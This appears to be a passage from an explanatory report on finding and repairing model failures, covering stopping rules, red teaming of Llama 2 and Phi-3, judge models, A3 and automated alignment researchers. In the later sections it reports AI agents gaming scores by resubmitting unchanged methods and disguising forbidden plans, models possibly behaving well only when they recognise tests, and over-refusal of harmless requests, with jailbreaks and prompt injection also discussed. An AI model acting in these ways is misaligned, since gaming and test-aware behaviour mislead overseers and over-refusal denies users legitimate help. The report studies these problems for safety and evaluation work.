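Search time is easier to measure but depends heavily on who is searching and with what tools. The tool alone cut the time for the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13. Members of the research team, who used other tricks, found more blatant injuries than the contractors did. A longer search time therefore shows that a model is more resistant to these testers and methods, but it doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

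To make the times comparable, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without saying which one it was. Other people confirmed that each reported failure contained an injury. A smaller team could let one tester search the old and new versions in random order. Without this comparison, an increase from 13 to 26 minutes might only mean the tester was getting bored.

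The earlier classifiers also misclassified most of the stories that the final classifier got wrong, which suggests that the repair didn't cause these faults. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten stories per classifier.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) also counted attempts. In its experiment, 127 remote workers tried to make OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini violate the order of priority among its instructions. Training the model on examples of this problem lowered the workers' success rate per attempt from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. Counting attempts is useful when testers work at different speeds, but it gives careful and careless attempts equal weight.

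### Rules for stopping

A search can show that failures exist, but a team that wants to know how often they occur needs a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 60 tests produce no failures, the upper bound p on the failure rate is 4.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is approximately 3/n for n tests without a failure, so 300 such tests lower it to about 1 per cent. The model's true failure rate may well be below the bound, but the tests aren't enough to establish that.

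One failure doesn't have to ruin the check if the team has planned for it. The following sample sizes all support the statement that the error rate is at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence:

| Failures in the sample | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

The team has to choose the row before it starts testing. If it tests 59 inputs, finds a failure and then extends the sample to 93, the confidence is below 95 per cent because the model has had a second chance to pass.

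Checking after every round creates the same problem. Suppose four successive versions of a model all have an error rate of 5 per cent, and the team stops at the first version that passes all 59 of a new set of random tests. The chance that one of the four passes is about 18 per cent. Requiring 86 clean tests at each check reduces that chance to below 5 per cent. Each check needs new tests, because a sample is useless as evidence once the model has been trained on its failures.

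Sixty tests from AdaTest can't replace this sample, because the search is biased toward failures and each accepted test influences the next ones. If 30 of those 60 tests fail, the model's error rate on the topic could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

If the target model passes a whole batch of hill-climbed tests, that is good evidence that the repair works near the earlier failures, where errors were once common, but little evidence about other parts of the topic. The tester can check for this by looking at the top of the list. If all the tests have the expectation "not negative" and the highest score is below one third, the model passed all 100 suggestions.

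The best source for a random sample is a record of real inputs. The team draws inputs on the topic and people label them, both without seeing the model's answers. For a rare topic, finding 60 relevant sentences may mean sorting through thousands. A keyword filter would speed up the search but miss unusual phrasings, which are often where the failures are.

If no real inputs exist, the generator can write the sample from fixed prompts. The team must then label all the valid tests, not only the top-ranked ones. The bound applies to the kind of sentence the generator writes, which may differ from what real users write.

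CoDev's stopping rule raises the same issue. Khani and Ribeiro assume the local and global models have converged once they agree on enough generated sentences, but they don't say how many are enough. The formula above gives an answer for an unselected sample. If the models agree on all 60 sentences in a random sample from the generator, they probably disagree on fewer than 5 per cent of the sentences it would write, though they could still share a mistake.

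A similar rule applies to search time. If failures turn up at a steady average rate, a tester has to search for about 90 minutes without finding one to show that finding a failure takes more than 30 minutes on average. The factor of three comes from the same 5 per cent chance as before. The result is a rough guide, because in real searches one discovery often leads quickly to several more.

A team can also stop when another round is no longer worth the effort. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes an automated coding loop in which each of three rounds brought an improvement, but the improvements became smaller. They also became harder to measure because fewer results changed. In the third round, only 49 results changed for one of the two models tested. A small gain at that stage can easily be chance, particularly if the round also caused regressions.

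It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. Once the usual search finds nothing, a second tester can try for an hour. If the second tester also finds nothing, the team can label the random sample. The number of clean tests to require depends on how much harm a failure would do. An error rate just under 5 per cent might be acceptable for sorting restaurant reviews but far too high for a safety filter that handles a million messages a day.

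### Adding up the labour

AdaTest's repairs took few labels by the standards of machine learning:

| | Duplicate questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Topics chosen for repair | 6 | 6 |
| Average rounds per topic | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| Average accepted tests per topic | 41.6 | 55.8 |
| Total rounds | 17 | 23 |
| Total accepted tests | about 250 | about 335 |

The 250 tests for duplicate questions repaired 11 topics in the CheckList suite, or about 23 labels for each repaired topic. That figure understates the labelling needed, because at least five of the 11 improved without any tests of their own. A team can't count on this and should budget about 42 tests for each topic it wants to repair. Setting a stricter limit than the experiment's 20 per cent failure rate would probably take more work.

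The totals leave out the suggestions that testers read and rejected, and Ribeiro and Lundberg don't report how many there were. In the AdaTest++ study, participants saved 1.67 tests per minute, including the time they spent reading and rejecting others. At that pace, 250 tests would take roughly two and a half hours, though those participants worked on different tasks and didn't have to wait for a model to retrain.

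Checking a repair can take more labels than making it. A final sample of 59 random tests for each of the six topics adds 354 labels to the 250 for the training tests. If a second person also labels the training tests, the total is more than 850. Someone also has to choose the topics, write the first five examples for each, set up the software and read the regressions after every fix. In the experiment, an existing CheckList suite had already shown which topics needed repair.

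Crowdsourcing involves the same hidden work on a larger scale. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, workers in the updated-model group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which 6,911 passed the label check. At least three people checked each sentence, so the check took at least 33,000 judgments, nearly five for every sentence kept. Sentences that had to fool a model took longer to write and check than ordinary ones, and cost about twice as much. With several workers in parallel, a round took about a day.

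The repair of the task-detection model is the best record of hours spent on a real product. Two people tested the model for an hour each and one person debugged it for three hours, roughly five person-hours in total. That total excludes the long earlier effort to collect data, label them and look for bugs with CheckList. It also excludes collecting and labelling the two new datasets that Ribeiro and Lundberg used to evaluate the repair.

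Failures take longer to find as the model improves. If a tester needs 13 minutes to find each one, collecting 50 takes about 11 hours. Once the time has doubled to 26 minutes, the next 50 take about 22 hours. Ziegler and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, and the training data from their last attack included about 3,000 stories that people had confirmed as injurious. Finding those at 13 minutes each would take around 660 hours, and that attack was only one of the three that together doubled the search time.

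A team that replaces its model can reuse some of its old labelled tests as training data, then label new examples of the failures that remain. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on sentences written to fool a different model, RoBERTa. ALBERT's accuracy on the researchers' test rose from 69.1 to 85.8 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent after training on the ordinary sentences.

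## Running the loop on chat models, and letting a model do the judging

Software can compare a classifier's label with the expectation, but a chat model writes free text, and a good reply can be worded in too many ways to list. The expectation for a chat model is therefore a written criterion. For example, if the model correctly says that 7 × 8 is 56 and the user insists on 54, the criterion might be "the reply maintains that the answer is 56". A person or another language model, called the *judge model*, decides whether the reply meets the criterion.

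The judge can also supply the test failure score. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), a report on Microsoft's Phi-3 family of small language models, GPT-4 rated the harm in replies from 0 (none) to 7 (severe). Graded scores like these make hill-climbing possible, as the classifier's probabilities did for AdaTest.

A team can fix the failures by fine-tuning on good replies to the failing prompts. It can also change the instructions or examples in the prompt and leave the weights alone. A third option is *preference training*, which needs two replies to each prompt and a judgment about which is better. Microsoft combined fine-tuning with a form of preference training called direct preference optimization. For a better reply y₊ and a worse reply y₋, it minimises

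L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(y₊) / p_old(y₊)) − log(p(y₋) / p_old(y₋)) ] )

Here p and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to a reply, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. L falls when the new model favours the better reply more strongly than the old model did. β controls how close the new model stays to the old one during training.

### Repeated rounds on Llama 2 and Phi-3

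Developers of chat models call the search for failures *red teaming*. People try to make the model misbehave so that the developers can fix it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes experts doing this repeatedly over several months. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) puts the number of experts at 350.

Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a reply that broke its rules. For the model with seven billion parameters, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so a tester needed about 33 minutes to find a failure at first and more than two hours at the end. On average, 90 per cent of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds no longer worked on each new model. The hourly rate fell by only 75 per cent, which suggests that the fixes worked better on known prompts than on new ones. This rate also depends on the testers' skill,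 as Ziegler and colleagues' search times do.

Microsoft called its procedure for Phi-3 a "break-fix" cycle. One team collected safety data, mixed them with ordinary preference data, trained several candidate models and ran benchmarks. A separate red team attacked the most promising candidates, and the first team used its findings to decide what data to add next. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75 per cent less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts. The reduction could be smaller on prompts from other people, because the red team's findings had guided the training.

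The models also refused many harmless requests, a side effect known as *over-refusal*. Microsoft measured it with XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0 | 23.2 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5 | 26.4 |

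Microsoft describes this as a trade-off and says Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium. But Llama 3 refused only six harmless prompts, while Phi-3-medium refused 31, and Llama 3 also refused slightly more of the harmful ones. Developers can evidently reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe on this test. Phi-2 is an older model, so the table doesn't show how much of the over-refusal the break-fix cycle caused.

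A later version, Phi-3.5-MoE, usually refused direct harmful requests in all four languages the red team tried. In longer conversations, the red team still got harmful content in every language, including English. A low failure rate on single prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely in longer conversations.

Other researchers replaced the human attackers with models. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) lists seven projects from 2023 and 2024 in which one model attacked and another defended over several rounds. One of them is MART, by Ge and colleagues.

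### From one bad reply to a repaired model

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an AI agent that needs only a single example of bad behaviour to start from. It works as follows:

1. The agent guesses what kind of prompt caused the bad reply.
2. It generates 20 prompts of that kind and 20 harmless counterparts.
3. It measures how often the target model fails on each set, then uses all the results so far to propose new kinds of prompt. Each differs from an earlier kind in at most two ways.
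4. It reserves some of the most unusual kinds for a final test and divides the rest between training and validation.
5. It fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the settings and the mixture of data after each attempt.

Ten iterations produced roughly 1,000 to 1,200 problematic prompts and as many harmless ones. For *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the harmless cases were conversations in which the user correctly pointed out a mistake. A model that avoided sycophancy by never changing its answer would fail these cases.

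The target was a failure rate below 5 per cent, with losses of no more than 1 per cent on general benchmarks and as few overcautious replies as possible. On the unusual sycophancy prompts, the repaired Qwen-2.5-7B failed 5.3 per cent of the time and was overcautious on 1.1 per cent of the harmless ones. With 20 examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, the model still failed 35 per cent of the time. An automatic prompt optimiser did better than the 20 examples here but worse in some other settings.

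Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed and trained on corrected replies to the 10 per cent that produced the worst behaviour. Selecting the worst failures was evidently not enough, because the resulting model still failed on 19 per cent of the validation prompts and was overcautious on 8.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

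A3's repaired model did less well on prompts that A3 hadn't written. On an existing sycophancy benchmark where lower scores are better, it improved from 68 to 42 per cent, so much of the problem remained. The method also worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. Settings that suited Qwen reduced Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark from 46 to 12 per cent. To prevent this, the agent used 85 per cent of the training budget for ordinary data, but the sycophancy failure rate then fell by only slightly more than 2 per cent. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety data to the general training mixture instead of repairing the finished model.

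### Setting the expected answer by vote

A3's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, received a description of the right behaviour with each prompt, but someone or something still has to decide what that behaviour is. *AutoTestForge* assigns this job to models, although only for classifiers with fixed labels. A language model writes a sentence template together with its intended label, and five classifiers, most of them trained on different datasets, vote on each resulting test:

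| Classifiers that agree with the intended label | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | AutoTestForge drops the test as too easy |
| 3 or 4 | It keeps the test |
| 0 to 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the test |

The classifiers were 86 to 97 per cent accurate on their own datasets. If five classifiers were each right 90 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of tests. But classifiers often share mistakes, and when most of them are wrong about a valid test, AutoTestForge rewrites the kind of test that a person would want to keep.

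It then changes words, adds personal attributes and introduces spelling errors, which can alter the meaning, as when "delicious food" might become "acceptable food". It limits such changes, but the final vote removes only tests on which all five classifiers agree with the intended label. A test with a wrong label can therefore stay in the suite even if all five classifiers reject that label, and a target model that answers it correctly will appear to fail.

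The final vote also affects the reported error rates. Every remaining test has a label that at least one of the five classifiers disagrees with, so on average the five are counted as failing at least 20 per cent of the suite, however good they are. Two of the four sentiment models that AutoTestForge tested were also voters. This makes it hard to interpret the average failure rate of 30.89 per cent on AutoTestForge's sentiment tests, compared with 15.97 per cent on CheckList's.

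The experiments give some reason to keep people involved in writing tests, too. Four large language models failed an average of 35.3 per cent of the sentiment tests developed from human templates, but only 20.5 per cent of those produced entirely by AI. When judging whether two sentences mean the same, however, they failed 34.5 per cent of the tests developed from human templates and 38.4 per cent of the AI-produced ones. The same doubts about labels apply to these figures.

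Dropping the easy tests also leaves a test-and-fix loop with fewer passing tests for detecting regressions.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the numbers

A judge model can miss a bad reply or reject a good one. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly rejects, the measured failure rate is

m = p · s + (1 − p) · f

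Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of bad replies and wrongly rejects 4 per cent of good ones. A model that fails 2 per cent of the time would have a measured failure rate of 5.7 per cent, so it would miss A3's target of 5 per cent even though its true rate is well below that. Even a perfect model would appear to fail 4 per cent of the time, and a team that kept fine-tuning on those "failures" would be training it to avoid good replies.

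Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

To estimate s and f, people have to label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must contain enough bad replies to estimate s, which gets harder as the model improves. The sample should also come from the current model, because a judge that was reliable on the old model's replies may misjudge the new one's.

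Zhang and colleagues don't report these error rates for their judge. They tried to make the judging easier by stating in the prompt whether the request was unsafe and what the reply should do. Microsoft's red team had people check the automatic scores and correct them where necessary.

### Letting a model choose the fix

A3 chooses data and settings, but its main method is always supervised fine-tuning. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* could also choose the training method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner present the same work on Anthropic's research blog under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The blog title omits "well-characterized", but that restriction is important because people had already defined and measured every problem the agents worked on.

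The ten problems were sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

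share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark, however much it improves on the others. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem.

Using several benchmarks was important. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and −11.9 per cent on a third, where the model got worse.

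Chen and colleagues also restricted what the agents could do about sycophancy in a model with two billion parameters:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a term comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7 |
| Any method | 26.4 |

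Each row comes from one search, so the difference between the first two rows means little. The other rows suggest that better tests and training examples may not be enough if a team always repairs its model by plain fine-tuning.

On all ten problems, the chosen repair method made the model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check for lost abilities didn't reject these methods because its samples were too small to reliably detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points.

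### The comparison with 28 researchers

People proposed fixes for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Anthropic views this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

The 28 researchers submitted 30 written proposals for Chen and colleagues to implement and had no chance to revise them. The agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts per problem. Choosing the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally effective, random variation would still put the highest score more than two and a half standard deviations above the method's true score.

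Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several searches, while the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20 per cent.

People also did much of the work that made the search possible. They chose the ten problems and the models, selected the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 replies from each benchmark before accepting it. They limited training time and how much ability a model could lose, and they prohibited copying answers from a stronger model. Human ideas about the fix made less difference, since 30 searches that started from a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 that didn't.

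A monitoring model found that agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In most of the others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method, but the monitor, also based on Claude, could have missed others.

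### Refusing more, and recognising tests

In two longer experiments, agents tried to fix ten safety problems at once in larger models. The scores came from Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model talks to the target model and another judges the conversations. The easiest way to score well is to refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did.

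For GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6 out of 100. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check, including one that scored 48.0. In a separate experiment with a single jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for the accepted ones. Without a test of harmless requests, the search would have favoured models that are safer mainly because they are less useful.

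A model could also learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. Chen and colleagues had the judge rate each conversation from 1, for no sign that the model recognised a test, to 10, for a model that says unprompted that someone is testing it. They rejected versions whose rating rose measurably. In the GLM experiment, 63 of the 73 rejected versions failed only the refusal check, so at most ten of the 340 scored versions can have failed the test-recognition check. Training against generated audits therefore rarely made the model talk about being tested. The model may still have recognised tests silently, since it would get a rating of 1 if it didn't mention them.

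Other results also suggest that test scores can keep rising without further improvement in behavior. Chen and colleagues used Petri to check deception methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking. Petri's harm rating was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method near the middle of the ranking and 5.7 for the top-ranked method. The top-ranked method therefore had no detectable advantage over the middle one in open conversation.

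They also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, while the released model closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet chose its method using the score on this same audit, so its 65 per cent is probably somewhat inflated. The audit also covered only ten problems, whereas the released model's training had to deal with many more.

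### The argument against reactive patching

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, object to the whole practice of repairing a deployed model error by error. Their position paper, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, rests on four premises:

1. A patch for one error often leaves its cause in place. In 2023, a car using automated driving hit a parked fire engine with its lights on. In 2025, the same system failed in a similar situation with a school bus. Chang and colleagues infer that the developer had patched only the first case.
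2. The remaining errors take longer and longer to appear, because users mostly encounter situations that the model already handles.
3. Errors that the developers fail to fix accumulate in a backlog.
4. Many errors share a cause, and a team can fix the whole group at once.

They conclude that developers should derive a "test space" from written requirements, such as driving handbooks. When an error occurs, developers should find the requirement it belongs to and fix how the model handles that requirement as a whole.

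A mathematical model supports the argument. It assumes M faulty scenarios in K equal groups, with one random scenario occurring per round. A single patch succeeds with probability p_R, and a group repair with probability p_P. The expected numbers of rounds until everything works are

T_single = (M / p_R) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

T_group = (K / p_P) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Take 100 scenarios in ten groups, with single patches succeeding 80 per cent of the time and group repairs only 40 per cent:

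| | Single patches | Group repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds until all scenarios work | 648 | 73 |
| Expected repair attempts | 125 | 25 |
| Expected backlog after 10 rounds | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Expected backlog after 100 rounds | 8.2 | 0.8 |

The second row follows from the model, since each scenario needs 1/0.8 attempts on average and each group needs 1/0.4. It shows that single patching takes so long mainly because, in about 523 of the 648 rounds, the model already handles the scenario that occurs.

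A test-and-fix loop avoids much of that wait, because the tester searches for the next failure instead of leaving users to find it. It can also use a single error to find related ones. In AdaTest, one failed sentence about immigration led to a whole topic, and A3 turns one bad reply into dozens of kinds of prompt. Anthropic describes another method from March 2026, abstractive red-teaming, which searches directly for categories of requests that reliably cause bad behaviour. The problems with patching users' complaints one by one are therefore also reasons to use adaptive testing.

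The evidence supports the first premise fairly well. For example, the prompt-injection fix that worked on one benchmark and failed on two others missed the cause. The second premise may be too weak, because real scenarios aren't equally common and the rarest would take longer to appear than the model predicts. On the other hand, users report common errors first, so early patches may prevent more harm than you would expect from the number of remaining scenarios, though this is not very reassuring if a rare error can kill someone.

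The most doubtful premise is the fourth, that a successful group repair fixes every scenario in the group and damages nothing else. AdaTest's first repair on immigration, for example, overcorrected. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out forgetting and say that it affects both approaches equally. But a broader repair may well do more damage, because it changes the answers to more inputs. It also takes more work. In the example above, group repairs need a fifth as many attempts, so they save repair work only if each takes less than five times as much work as a single patch.

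Developers must also know the groups in advance. Written requirements cover only what the people writing them thought of. CheckList had the same weakness, and Chang and colleagues list finding all the relevant conditions as an open problem. They accept that a quick patch makes sense in an emergency, and that patching may be enough when errors are few, have little in common or are much harder to fix as a group. Their paper has no experiment comparing the two approaches on a real system.

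A team can combine the two approaches by taking its first topics from the requirements, using the testing loop to find failures in those topics, and adding a topic whenever a failure doesn't fit an existing one.
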